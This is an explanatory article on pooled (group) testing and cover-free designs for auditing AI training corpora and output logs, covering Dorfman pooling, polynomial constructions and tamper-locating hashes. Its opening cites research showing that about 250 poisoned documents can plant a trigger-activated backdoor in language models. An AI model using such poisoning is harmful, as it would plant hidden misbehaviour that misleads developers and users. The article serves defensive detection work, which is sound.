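# Pooled testing with cover-free designs for finding a few harmful items in AI training data and output logs

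## What pooled testing is and when it saves work

Pooled testing finds a few bad items among many good ones by testing them in groups. If a group tests negative, that one test clears every item in it. If it tests positive, at least one item is bad, and the tester still has to work out which. Mathematicians call the subject group testing. It began with blood samples in the 1940s. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) lists later uses, including finding faulty components, rare genetic conditions, broken links in computer networks and altered files.

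AI developers have a similar problem. Language models' training data and output logs are too large for anyone to read through, but a very small number of items in them can matter. One worry is poison, meaning training data that someone has planted to make a model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, while 100 were not. This held even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a different attack and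 still measured some effect when poison was one part in 200,000 of the corpus.

People search training data for illegal images as well as for poisoned examples. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, the set contained more than 120 images of identified or known victims, or roughly one image in 5,800.

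The running example is a corpus of n = 1,000,000 documents, of which at most ten are harmful. The auditor can check one document or several together, and wants to identify every harmful one. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. Ten is fewer than the hundred documents that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but for some material even one harmful document is too many.

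Checking a million documents separately takes a million tests. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) called manual verification of individual documents "virtually impossible" at the size of a pretraining set. A language model can now read the documents, but each check costs money, so the number and price of the checks still matter.

### Why a random sample is not enough

The auditor could save work by reading only a random sample. Suppose the auditor reads a share f of the corpus. The auditor then misses each harmful document with probability 1 − f, and misses all ten with probability very close to (1 − f)¹⁰. For that probability to be 5%, 1 − f must equal the tenth root of 0.05, which is about 0.741, so f is about 0.259. The auditor must therefore read about 258,900 documents, or 26% of the corpus, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Plant inspectors do the same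 calculation when they decide how much of a shipment to open, and the sample-size formula of the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) gives the same answer for these numbers.

That figure is for finding one harmful document. For a 95% chance that the sample contains all ten, f¹⁰ must reach 0.95, so the auditor has to read 99.5% of the corpus. Sampling is therefore useful for learning whether a corpus has many harmful documents, but not for removing a few. Dorfman (1943) made the same distinction in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, writing that a sample is fine for deciding whether to reject a whole production batch but "will clearly not suffice" for weeding out individual bad units.

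### Dorfman's two rounds

Dorfman was writing about the US Army's syphilis screening, which took one laboratory analysis for every man called up. He proposed mixing the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If it was negative, one analysis would clear all five. If it was positive, the laboratory would test each of the five separately.

Larger pools reduce the number of tests in the first round but increase the number of retests in the second. With n items in pools of size r, the first round takes n/r tests. If k items are harmful, then in the worst case each is in a different pool, and the second round takes kr tests. The sum n/r + kr is smallest when the two terms are equal, at r = √(n/k), and the total is then at most 2√(nk).

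In the running example, the best pool size is √100,000, or about 316 documents. The first round takes 3,165 tests. At most ten pools test positive, and retesting their contents takes at most 3,160 more. The total is at most 6,325 tests instead of a million, and the procedure finds every harmful document as long as the tests are sound.

The saving depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that are harmful. Dorfman calculated averages, whereas the bound above covers the worst case, and his table shows the saving shrinking as prevalence rises. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pools hold 11 people and save 80% of the tests. The saving is 57% at a prevalence of 5%, 28% at 15%, and 1% at 30%. Oversized pools fail for a similar reason. *Detecting Deficiencies* (2014) gives the example of mixing a million blood samples into one, which would no doubt test positive and teach nobody anything.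 Ten harmful items in a million is a prevalence of 0.001%, which is far below any in Dorfman's table and very well suited to pooling.

### Choosing pools as results arrive, or all at once

Dorfman's scheme is adaptive, meaning the second round depends on the results of the first. An auditor willing to wait for more rounds can use far fewer tests. In binary splitting, the auditor tests a block of documents and, if it is positive, tests half of it. If that half is positive, the auditor continues searching within it, and if it is negative, the auditor clears it and searches the other half. Each step halves the block until one harmful document is left.

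Aldridge and colleagues describe a version that first divides the corpus into k blocks, here ten blocks of 100,000 documents. Finding each harmful document takes at most 18 tests, one for the block and 17 for the halvings. Ten more tests confirm that nothing remains in any block, so the total is at most 190, which is close to the minimum. There are about 2^177.5 ways to choose ten documents from a million, and t yes-or-no results can distinguish only 2^t cases, so any plan that is certain to succeed needs at least 178 tests.

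The drawback is that some tests have to wait for the results of others. If all ten harmful documents sit in one block, 181 of those tests have to run one after another. A non-adaptive design avoids this by fixing every pool before any result comes in, so all the tests can run at the same time. Each item has to go into several overlapping pools because there is no second round to retest the items in a positive pool.

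The simplest way to read the results is elimination decoding (COMP). The auditor clears every item that appears in a negative pool and treats the rest as suspects. *Group Testing with Error Correction* gives a small example with ten samples in six pools, where samples 3 and 7 are harmful.

| Pool | Samples in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 8 | positive |
| B | 1, 4, 5, 9 | negative |
| C | 2, 4, 6, 9, 10 | negative |
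| D | 1, 6, 7, 10 | positive |
| E | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 | positive |
| F | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | positive |

Pool B clears samples 1, 4, 5 and 9, and pool C also clears 2, 6 and 10, which leaves 3, 7 and 8. Sample 7 must be harmful because it is the only remaining suspect in pool D, which tested positive. Sample 8 is harmless, but the tests cannot show this because the two harmful samples, 3 and 7, turned all of its pools (A, E and F) positive. A better decoding method would not help, because if 7 and 8 were the harmful samples instead, the six results would have been the same.

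The six tests still cut the ten candidates to three, and testing items 3 and 8 separately would show which of the three are harmful. A cover-free design arranges the pools so that no harmless item can be hidden in this way, which lets an auditor identify the harmful items from the first round alone.

### What a pool may cost

So far we have measured work only by the number of tests. Dorfman said his scheme was worth using only if prevalence was low and observing a group was easier or cheaper than observing its members separately. Much of the later theory takes the second condition for granted. *Detecting Deficiencies*, for instance, counts every test as one unit, whatever the size of the group.

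A better model includes a fixed cost a for each test and an extra cost b for each item in the pool, so testing a pool of size r costs a + br. Statisticians who design disease surveys use the same form. In *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments*, Yeh, Wong and Zhou (2025) treat the laboratory assay as the fixed cost and enrolling each person as the per-item cost. They accept ignoring pool size only when the assay is the main expense and forming larger pools takes negligible extra effort. Huang, Huang and Shedden warn in *Cost considerations for efficient group testing studies* that treating either cost as zero may be wrong in many cases. In their example of estimating chlamydia prevalence, the best design included pools of 150, the maximum allowed, when enrolment was free. When enrolment made up 40% or more of the cost of testing one person, the largest pool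 in the best design was about 77.

Now take a non-adaptive design with t tests that puts each of n items in w pools. The pool sizes add up to wn, so the design costs ta + wnb. Separate tests cost n(a + b). The design is cheaper when

ta + wnb < na + nb,

which rearranges to

(n − t)a > (w − 1)nb.

The left side is the fixed work saved on the tests the auditor no longer runs. The right side is the extra work of handling every item w times instead of once. When t is much smaller than n, the condition is roughly a > (w − 1)b. If each document goes into 21 pools, the fixed work per test has to be more than twenty times the work of adding one document to it.

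Pooled testing saves work only if testing a large pool takes little more work than testing a single item. Blood testing easily meets this condition because the expense is in the analysis, and another drop of serum adds almost nothing. A person reading documents does not meet it. A batch of 316 documents takes about 316 times as long to read as one, so the value of a is close to zero, and a design that makes the person read every document 21 times takes 21 times as long as reading the corpus once.

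The same calculation applies to adaptive plans, and it can reverse their ranking by number of tests. Dorfman's scheme handles each document once in the first round and at most 3,160 of them again in the second, so it involves barely more handling than separate tests. Binary splitting needs only 190 tests, but it repeatedly puts the same documents into new pools and handles about 3 million in total, counting repeats. The table gives worst-case costs for the running example in millions of b, calculated from the formulas above.

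| Fixed cost of one test | Separate tests | Dorfman's two rounds | Binary splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10b | 11 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000b | 1,001 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000b | 10,001 | 64 | 4.9 |

No entry is below 1, because an audit that promises to clear every document has to put each one in at least one pool, and so always costs at least nb. Pooling can save only the fixed part of the cost. If that part is a tenth of the cost of a separate test, no design can save more than a tenth.

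The Covid-19 pandemic showed that the value of pooling depends heavily on the price of a single test. Pooling attracted great interest while laboratory tests were scarce and expensive, and the University of Cambridge screened its students in pools of about eight. Dorfman's method was the most widely used, partly because it needs only two rounds of a slow test. But Aldridge and colleagues recount that pooling never became very common, and that quick, cheap home tests ended up mattering more. Home tests were less accurate, but each cost so little that pooling samples would have saved little money.

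### What the arithmetic assumes

Even when the costs are right, the guarantees above hold only under three assumptions.

We treat each document as either harmful or harmless, regardless of what else is in the corpus. This excludes degrees of harm and documents that are harmful only in combination.

Basic pooled testing assumes that a pool tests positive whenever it contains a harmful item and negative otherwise. Dorfman could rely on this assumption because, as he remarked in a footnote, syphilis tests are sensitive enough to give positive results at great dilutions. Other tests become less likely to detect a harmful item as more harmless ones share its pool, an effect called dilution. A missed detection is the worst kind of error for elimination decoding, because a single false negative clears every item in the pool, including the harmful one, even if all the other pools that contain it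 test positive.

The auditor designs the pools on the assumption that at most d items are harmful. In the running example, d is ten. Aldridge and colleagues call it unrealistic in most applications to assume that the exact number of harmful items is known, though the auditor can estimate it with a small preliminary set of pooled tests. Setting d slightly too low only adds some extra checks. If the tests are accurate, elimination never clears a harmful document, so an eleventh one can only leave some harmless documents among the suspects. If d is far too low, pooling saves little work. For example, if 10,000 documents in the corpus were harmful and scattered at random, about 96% of Dorfman's pools of 316 would test positive, and the auditor would have to check nearly every document individually.

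## How cover-free designs guarantee identification

In the six-pool example, samples 3 and 7 together covered every pool that held sample 8. A d-cover-free design prevents this as long as no more than d items are harmful. A design is d-cover-free if, for every item and every choice of d others, at least one pool contains that item and none of the d others.

The six-pool design fails even for d = 1. Sample 3 goes into pools A and F, and sample 8 goes into A, E and F. If only sample 8 were harmful, both of sample 3's pools would test positive, so elimination could not rule out sample 3.

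Many papers state the condition with a matrix instead. The matrix has one row for each pool and one column for each item, with a 1 where the item is in the pool and a 0 where it is not. It is d-disjunct if, for any column and any d others, some row has a 1 in that column and a 0 in all d others. Each column lists the pools that contain an item, so a d-disjunct matrix and a d-cover-free family are the same object, as Parida and Moura (2026) point out in *Cover-free families on graphs*. They trace the idea to Kautz and Singleton, who called such designs superimposed codes in 1964.

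### Why elimination finds exactly the harmful items

Suppose at most d items are harmful and every test result is correct. Every pool containing a harmful item tests positive, so elimination never clears a harmful item.

For any harmless item, we can choose d other items that include all the harmful ones, filling in with harmless items if there are fewer than d. Because the design is d-cover-free, some pool contains the original harmless item and none of those d. That pool contains nothing harmful, so it tests negative and elimination clears the item. The remaining suspects are therefore exactly the harmful items.

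No weaker condition guarantees that elimination will clear every harmless item. If the pools of some d items covered all the pools of another item, those d might be the harmful ones, and elimination would then keep a harmless item on the list. The proof also depends on accurate tests, though Ngo and Rudra (2011), in *Error-correcting group testing matrices*, define designs that tolerate a limited number of wrong results.

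The auditor can check from the results whether d was set high enough. If more than d items are harmful, all of them stay on the list of suspects, so the list has more than d entries. If at most d are harmful, the list has at most d entries. In the running example, a list of ten or fewer documents proves that the corpus held at most ten harmful documents and that the list is correct. A longer list means that the corpus held more than ten, so d was too low.

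### Separable designs

A slightly weaker design, called d-separable, is enough if the auditor only needs the pool results to determine which items are harmful and will accept any decoding method. In a d-separable design, any two different sets of at most d items produce different sets of positive pools.

Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2014) give an example for d = 1 in *Finding Defectives*. We number the million documents from 1 and write each number with 20 binary digits. The first pool holds every document whose first digit is 1, the second every document whose second digit is 1, and so on. If one document is harmful, reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives its number in binary. If none is harmful, all 20 results are negative.

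Elimination does not work on this design. Document 3 ends in the digits 11 and document 1 ends in 01, so every pool that holds document 1 also holds document 3. If document 3 is harmful, elimination cannot clear document 1. Assigning every document to the same number of pools, but in a different combination, fixes this because two different combinations of equal size can never contain one another. With 23 pools there are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11, which is enough for a million documents, while 22 pools allow at most 705,432 combinations. In this case, elimination requires three extra tests.

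For larger d, separable designs are hard to decode. The obvious method is to try every possible set of harmful items until one matches the results. For ten harmful documents in a million, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets, so no computer could finish. Elimination requires checking each document's pools only once.

The auditor gives up little by insisting on a cover-free design. Every d-cover-free design is d-separable, because elimination recovers the harmful set from the results, so two different sets of at most d items cannot give the same results. Conversely, Ngo and Rudra (2011), in *Combinatorial Group Testing*, note that a d-separable design is always (d − 1)-cover-free. If d − 1 items covered all the pools of another item, adding that item to them would not turn any more pools positive, so two different sets of at most d items would give the same results. A design that can identify up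 to eleven harmful documents by any method is therefore cover-free for ten.

### Every shared item needs at least d + 1 pools

A d-cover-free design requires more handling because every item must either be alone in at least one pool or sit in at least d + 1 pools. Otherwise, some item would sit in d or fewer pools and share each of them with at least one other item. Choosing one of these other items from each pool would give at most d items that together appear in every pool containing the original item, which a d-cover-free design does not allow. *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) uses the same argument as a step in a longer proof.

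In a design with t pools, at most t items can each have a pool to themselves. In the running example, where d is ten, nearly all the documents must therefore each go into at least 11 pools.

This puts a floor under the price at which a cover-free design can pay. As before, let a test on r items cost a + br. At most t items get away with a single pool, and the other n − t need at least d + 1, so the design handles at least t + (n − t)(d + 1) items, counting repeats. Separate tests handle n. The extra handling is at least (n − t)d, and in return the auditor runs n − t fewer tests. The design can be cheaper only if (n − t)a is more than (n − t)db, which simplifies to

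a > db.

Any d-cover-free design with fewer tests than documents can find up to d harmful documents with less work than separate tests only if the fixed work in each test is more than d times the work of adding one document to a pool. For example, if the design allows for up to ten harmful documents, the fixed work must be more than ten times as large.

### Building a design from polynomials

The easiest way to make a design cover-free is to limit how many pools any two items share. Suppose every item goes into w pools and no two items share more than s of them. Any d other items then cover at most ds of an item's pools. If ds is less than w, at least one of the item's pools contains none of those d items, so the design is d-cover-free.

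Kautz and Singleton used polynomials to keep overlaps small. Their construction works in a finite field, a set of q elements in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work as usual. If q is prime, the elements are the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and sums and products are replaced by their remainders after division by q. Fields also exist when q is a power of a prime, such as 32, with somewhat different rules for multiplication.

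Each item gets its own polynomial with k coefficients from the field,

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

There are qᵏ such polynomials, so the design can hold up to qᵏ items. The auditor chooses m elements of the field as evaluation points. There is one pool for every evaluation point x and possible value y, and the item with polynomial f goes into pool (x, f(x)) for each x. Each evaluation point therefore divides the corpus into q pools of qᵏ⁻¹ items, so there are qm pools in total and every item belongs to m of them.

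Two items share a pool only at a point where their polynomials have the same value. At such a point the difference between the two polynomials is zero. That difference is itself a polynomial with at most k coefficients, and unless it is zero everywhere it has at most k − 1 roots. Two items therefore share at most k − 1 pools, and d items can cover at most d(k − 1) of another's. It follows that

m = d(k − 1) + 1

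points are enough for a d-cover-free design, provided the field has that many elements to choose from.

The list of a polynomial's values at the chosen points is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. Codewords for different messages differ in most positions, so a few transmission errors cannot turn one message into another. In pooled testing, the same property means that any two items share at most a few pools.

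### Twenty-five items by hand

With q = 5, k = 2 and d = 2, there are 25 polynomials of the form a + bx. The formula gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 evaluation points, so the design has 15 pools of five items. The item with polynomial a + bx has the number 5b + a + 1. Item 7, for example, has the polynomial 1 + x, whose values at the points 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 3. Item 19 has the polynomial 3 + 3x, whose values at those points are 3, 6 and 9, which leave remainders of 3, 1 and 4 after division by 5.

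| Value | Pool at x = 0 | Pool at x = 1 | Pool at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 1, 10, 14, 18, 22 | 1, 9, 12, 20, 23 |
| 1 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 2, 6, 15, 19, 23 | 2, 10, 13, 16, 24 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | 3, 7, 11, 20, 24 | 3, 6, 14, 17, 25 |
| 3 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 25 | 4, 7, 15, 18, 21 |
| 4 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 | 5, 8, 11, 19, 22 |

Each column contains all 25 items once, and no two items appear together in more than one pool.

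Suppose items 7 and 19 are harmful. At x = 0 the pools for values 1 and 3 test positive, at x = 1 those for 1 and 2, and at x = 2 those for 3 and 4. The other nine pools test negative. Item 4 is in two positive pools because it shares one with item 19 at x = 0 and another with item 7 at x = 2. But its pool at x = 1 contains only harmless items (4, 8, 12, 16 and 25), so that pool tests negative and rules item 4 out. Items 2, 11, 15, 22 and 24 are also in two positive pools each, and their third pools are negative. Items 7 and 19 are the only ones whose three pools all test positive.

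If item 12 is also harmful, there are more harmful items than the design allows for. Item 12 makes item 4's last pool positive, so elimination leaves items 4, 7, 12 and 19 as suspects. A design for d = 2 should leave at most two, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong. Adding a fourth evaluation point, x = 3, would clear item 4, because its pool there contains only items 4, 6, 13, 20 and 22 and is negative. Demczyk (2025), in *Algorithms for generating cover-free families*, prints the resulting design, which has 20 pools and is cover-free for d = 3.

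At this size the saving is small, and better designs than the polynomial one exist. Parida and Moura list a design for d = 2 that handles 26 items in 13 tests. Polynomials are more useful for large corpora, where checking every combination of items is infeasible. Even for the 25-item design with 20 pools, a direct check would involve 12,650 sets of four items, while the argument about roots covers every case at once.

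### A million documents in 992 pools

The running example uses q = 32 and k = 4, which gives 32⁴ = 1,048,576 polynomials, enough for the million documents with 48,576 left over. For d = 10, the formula requires 10 × 3 + 1 = 31 evaluation points, and the field has enough elements because it has 32. The design has 32 × 31 = 992 pools, each with room for 32,768 documents, and each document goes into 31 pools.

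A program can work out any document's pools from its number alone, so the auditor doesn't need to store a table of a million columns. The program writes the number as 20 binary digits and splits them into four blocks of five. Each block stands for one of the 32 field elements, and these four elements are the coefficients.

Ten harmful documents turn at most ten of the 32 pools positive at each point, or 310 of the 992 pools in all. If the harmful documents are scattered at random, a typical harmless document has about eight positive pools and 23 negative ones among its 31, and any one negative pool is enough to clear it. The design has this large margin because it also covers the worst case, in which each of the ten harmful documents shares three pools with the same harmless document, with no overlap. Thirty of the harmless document's pools are then positive, but the 31st is negative and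 clears it.

The auditor could choose a different k. The table shows the smallest suitable field for three values of k, all with d = 10. The last column, calculated from the cost formula, gives the fixed cost a above which each design is cheaper than a million separate tests.

| k | q | Tests | Pools per document | Places per pool | Cheaper than separate tests when a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
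| 2 | 1,009 | 11,099 | 11 | 1,009 | about 10b |
| 3 | 101 | 2,121 | 21 | 10,201 | about 20b |
| 4 | 32 | 992 | 31 | 32,768 | about 30b |

With k = 2, each document goes into 11 pools, the minimum of d + 1. Raising k at first reduces the number of tests but adds handling. Raising it to k = 5 would increase both, because the design would need 41 evaluation points. The field would then need at least 41 elements, and the number of tests would rise to 1,681.

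The design with the fewest tests is often not the cheapest. By the same cost formula, the 992-pool design costs less than the 2,121-pool design only when a is more than about 8,900b. When a is below about 4,800b, Dorfman's two-round method costs less in the worst case than any of the three designs, and the reason to choose a cover-free design is that its single round saves time.

Demczyk's tables include designs for up to ten trillion items and d = 25, and no design in them needs more than 18,744 tests.

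### How few tests could be enough

The 992-pool design uses more than five times the counting minimum of 178 tests, which binary splitting nearly reaches. Some of the extra tests are needed because every pool is fixed in advance, and some may be needed only because nobody has found a better design.

Mathematicians have tried to do better by choosing the pools at random. Ngo and Rudra (2011), in *Probabilistic Upper Bounds*, replace the polynomials with lists of random values. In each of m rounds, every document goes at random into one of q groups, and each group is a pool. ("Round" here only means one way of dividing up the corpus, and all the tests can still run at the same time.) Fix ten documents and one other. The ten cover the other's pool in a given round with probability

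p = 1 − (1 − 1/q)¹⁰,

and they cover its pools in all m rounds with probability pᵐ. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵⁹ ways to choose the ten documents and the other one. If that number times pᵐ is less than 1, the expected number of failures is less than one, so at least one way of drawing the groups has no failures at all and is cover-free.

With q = 15, p is about 0.498 and 197 rounds are enough, which makes 2,955 tests. That is three times as many as the polynomials need, so the random argument doesn't help in the running example. It does better when the corpus is very large relative to d. In general, q has to be roughly proportional to d. The number of rounds has to grow with the logarithm of the number of choices, and that logarithm is roughly d log(n/d). The number of tests is the product of q and the number of rounds, so it is of order d² log(n/d), whereas the number in Kautz and Singleton's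 construction grows as d²(log n / log d)². If d is fixed and the corpus keeps growing, their construction eventually needs more tests. Aldridge and colleagues point to a construction by Porat and Rothschild that needs order d² log n tests and uses no randomness, and Demczyk charts the corpus size at which it starts to need fewer tests than the polynomials for each d.

Several proofs show that every d-cover-free design for a large enough corpus needs at least a constant times d² log n / log d pools. Aldridge and colleagues report constants of 1/8 and 1/4 with logarithms to base 2, and about 1/2 when d is large but fixed. For ten harmful documents in a million, these constants give about 75, 150 and 300 pools. The formulas hold only in the limit, so none of these figures is a strict minimum for the running example. They also do not rule out a design with far fewer than 992 pools.

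The upper and lower bounds thus differ by a factor of about log d. In 2011 Ngo and Rudra called closing this gap "the major open question in group testing theory". It was still open in May 2026, when Parida and Moura gave the same two bounds as the best known. The gap closes if d grows as a fixed power of n, because log n / log d is then a constant. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) notes that Kautz and Singleton's construction matches the lower bound up to a constant factor in this case.

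Two results from October 2026 give lower bounds on the number of tests in any d-cover-free design with fewer tests than items. Huang and Liu proved a bound of d² + d + 2, and Hu and Zhang (2026) raised it to (d + 1)² in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*. For d = 10, the higher bound is 121 tests, which is below the 178 that counting already requires.

### Accepting a small chance of error

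The factor d² arises because one fixed set of pools must work for every possible set of harmful documents. An auditor who can accept a small risk of failure needs far fewer tests.

If ten particular documents are harmful and the auditor draws the random groups described earlier without reference to them, with 15 groups in each round, the pools have to work only for that one combination instead of all 2.8 × 10⁵⁹. It is enough that the ten harmful documents do not cover any of the million others. The expected number of false suspects after m rounds is about 1,000,000 × 0.498ᵐ. After 27 rounds it is below 0.007, so 405 tests identify the ten documents exactly with a probability of more than 99%. The number of rounds now grows with log n instead of d log(n/d), and the total number of tests is of order d log n.

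A failure does little harm, since the only possible error is an extra suspect, which one more check would clear. If the auditor is willing to do those checks anyway, 17 rounds are enough. They take 255 tests and leave, on average, about seven harmless documents among the suspects, along with the ten harmful ones. Checking each suspect separately brings the average total to about 272 tests. This plan has two stages, like Dorfman's, and always gives the right answer, though the number of tests it takes depends on chance.

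Better decoding can reduce the number of tests further. Aldridge and colleagues describe designs that put every item in about the same number of randomly chosen pools. As the corpus grows, these designs need hardly more tests than the counting bound, provided the number of harmful items grows more slowly than about n^0.409. Ten in a million is well within that range, since ten is n^(1/6). The decoding methods for these designs are more complicated than elimination but still run in reasonable time. Because the result describes the limit for very large corpora, an auditor with a million documents will probably need somewhat more than the bound of 178 tests.

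The small chance of error is an average over the random draw of the pools, so it applies only if the harmful documents do not depend on that draw. Aldridge and colleagues relay an argument by Gilbert and colleagues that a design certain to succeed is one that would withstand an opponent who sees the pools before choosing which items to make harmful. The 405-test design has no guarantee against such an opponent, but the 992-pool design still works if there are at most ten harmful documents. An auditor who draws the pools in secret after the corpus is final can safely use the 405-test design.

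P-BEST, a coronavirus testing method that Shental and colleagues published in 2020, involves the same trade-off. It pooled 384 samples into 48 tests, an eighth of the usual number, in a single round. Each sample went into six pools, and each pool held 48 samples. The method identified up to five carriers among the 384 samples.

P-BEST's design, which puts 384 samples into 48 pools with six pools per sample, is too small to guarantee that elimination always finds five carriers. If two samples shared two pools, four more samples could cover the first one's other four pools, unless it had a pool to itself. Samples without a pool to themselves could therefore share at most one pool with any other sample. Each sample's six pools make 15 pairs, and 48 pools make only 1,128 pairs, which is enough for about 75 such samples but not for 384. A Kautz–Singleton design of the same size, with q = 8, k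 = 3 and six evaluation points, guarantees that elimination finds up to two carriers. P-BEST could go up to five because it only had to work for most sets of carriers. To guarantee finding every set of five among the 384 samples, Kautz and Singleton's construction would need 11 evaluation points and a field of at least 11 elements, for a total of at least 121 tests.

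## Finding altered documents in a frozen corpus with pooled hashes

Suppose a developer has checked a corpus and approved it for training. Before training starts, someone with access to the storage could swap a few documents for poisoned ones. An auditor wants to find every document that differs from the approved version without keeping a second copy of the corpus.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than 32-byte strings, but nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256.

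The assumptions of pooled testing hold almost perfectly with hashes. Here "harmful" means altered since approval. The auditor stores one hash for each pool at approval and computes it again later. If any of the 32,768 documents in a pool has changed, the hash changes as surely as it would in a pool of two, so there is no dilution. The hash stays the same if no document has changed, so there are no false alarms. Whether one document has changed also doesn't depend on the others. The only assumption still in doubt is that at most d documents have changed.

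### Making and checking the record

For the running example, the auditor makes the record in three steps:

1. Number the documents and hash each one.
2. For each of the 992 pools, join the hashes of its documents in numerical order and hash the result.
3. Hash the whole corpus once, and store this hash with the other 992 where nobody who can edit the corpus can change them.

Before training, the auditor hashes the whole corpus again. If the result matches the original hash, nothing has changed. Otherwise, the auditor recomputes the 992 pool hashes and clears every document that belongs to a pool whose hash still matches. If at most ten documents have changed, the documents not cleared are exactly the changed ones.

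This procedure comes from *Locating modifications in signed data for partial data integrity* by Idalino, Moura and colleagues (2015). They point out that it needs a non-adaptive design because the hashes have to exist before anyone knows where the changes will be. Once someone has tampered with the corpus, the auditor no longer has the approved documents needed to compute a reference hash for a new pool.

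Hashing each document separately first avoids processing the full corpus 31 times. Each document adds only its 32-byte hash to 31 pools, or about 1 GB of extra hashing for a million documents. At the speed Idalino and colleagues measured on a desktop computer, about 5.5 nanoseconds per byte, that would take five or six seconds.

Separate hashes also keep the boundaries between documents clear. Idalino, Moura and Adams (2019), in *Modification tolerant signature schemes*, warn that joining the contents can give wrong results. For example, someone could move a sentence from the end of one document to the start of the next one in the pool. The joined text would stay the same, so the pool's hash would still match and elimination would clear two altered documents.

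The document numbering also has to stay fixed. If someone deletes document 500 and the auditor renumbers the rest, every later document moves to different pools and nearly all the hashes change. Kamers, Zambonin and colleagues (2026), in *Partial integrity, authenticity and belongingness using modification-tolerant signature schemes*, call this a cascade effect. The auditor should therefore leave a deleted document's number unused.

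### Protecting the record

An attacker who can edit the record can make it match the altered corpus. *Indexing Information for Data Forensics* (Goodrich, Atallah and Tamassia, 2006) introduced a pooled scheme in which the auditor keeps only a secret key. The scheme uses keyed hashes, which an attacker cannot compute without the key, and hides them in the arrangement of the data. The paper's examples include a student who changes a grade in a university database and an intruder who edits system logs.

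In a list, for instance, the order of the entries can carry the hidden record. The order of a million documents can encode about 2.3 MB. Changing some entries can damage part of the record, so Goodrich and colleagues store d + 1 copies of it. For d = 10, eleven copies of a 32 kB record would take about 350 kB, which easily fits in 2.3 MB.

They choose the pools at random, so the scheme locates up to d changes with high probability rather than with certainty. They prove this for d growing almost as fast as n^(1/4) for lists and n^(1/3) for balanced search trees. Their formula gives 11,088 pools for the running example, about eleven times as many as the polynomial design. They assume that the attacker changes the entries but not their arrangement, because shuffling the corpus would destroy the hidden record. They leave the full security proof to a later version.

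Idalino and colleagues use a digital signature instead. The auditor signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is genuine, so the list can be distributed with the data. They prove that the procedure returns exactly the changed blocks if the signature is valid, at most d blocks have changed, and the hash function has no collisions.

Their tests used files of up to 1 MB, where pooling saves little space. For a 256 kB file in 256 blocks with d = 10, the design needed 176 pools. Signing took 4.9 milliseconds instead of 2.9, and locating ten altered blocks took 3.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary signature check. The saving is much larger in one of Kamers and colleagues' tests, which put 14,641 blocks into 121 pools with d = 3. The whole signature took 6,326 bytes, while one 32-byte hash per block would have taken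 about 469,000. Signing took about 70 milliseconds, not counting the time to split the file and build the design.

Idalino, Moura and Adams supplied the security proof that the 2015 paper lacked, showing that anyone who could forge a pooled signature could also forge the underlying ordinary signature or find a hash collision. They also showed how to restore very small blocks. In a cover-free design, each altered block has at least one pool that contains no other altered block, so a program can try every possible content for that block until the pool's hash matches. In their example, a 1 GB file divided into single bytes needs a signature of only about 20 kB to locate and repair up to four altered bytes. Documents are too long to guess, so the auditor would need to fetch them from a backup, but only the altered ones.

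A developer may have to remove documents after approval, for example after a copyright complaint. To allow this, Idalino, Moura and Adams sign each pool's hash separately. Whoever removes a document also deletes the signatures of all its pools, so nothing in the record reveals what the document contained. If at most d documents are missing, every remaining document still belongs to at least one pool whose signature anyone can check. With 256-byte signatures, the record for the running example would grow to about 254 kB.

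Output logs are harder to protect than a frozen corpus because they keep growing. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures*, consider an intruder who edits a log to hide an attack. Combining the signatures of all the entries into one saves space, but then a single altered entry makes the whole log untrustworthy. Hartung and colleagues instead combine the signatures in cover-free pools, which show which entries are still valid. As the log grows, the design must expand without changing the old pools. In earlier explicit constructions, the combined signature grew in proportion to the log. Idalino and Moura (2022), in *Nested Cover-Free Families for Unbounded Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures*, found sequences of designs in which the signature grows much more slowly, in some cases at close to the best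 possible rate.

### Is the smaller record worth having?

The 992 pool hashes take about 32 kB. One hash for each of the million documents would take 32 MB, a thousand times as much but still very little storage. The longer list is also more useful because it locates any number of changes and lets the auditor check one document without touching the others. To check a document against a pool hash, the auditor also needs the hashes of all the other documents in that pool, up to 32,767 of them.

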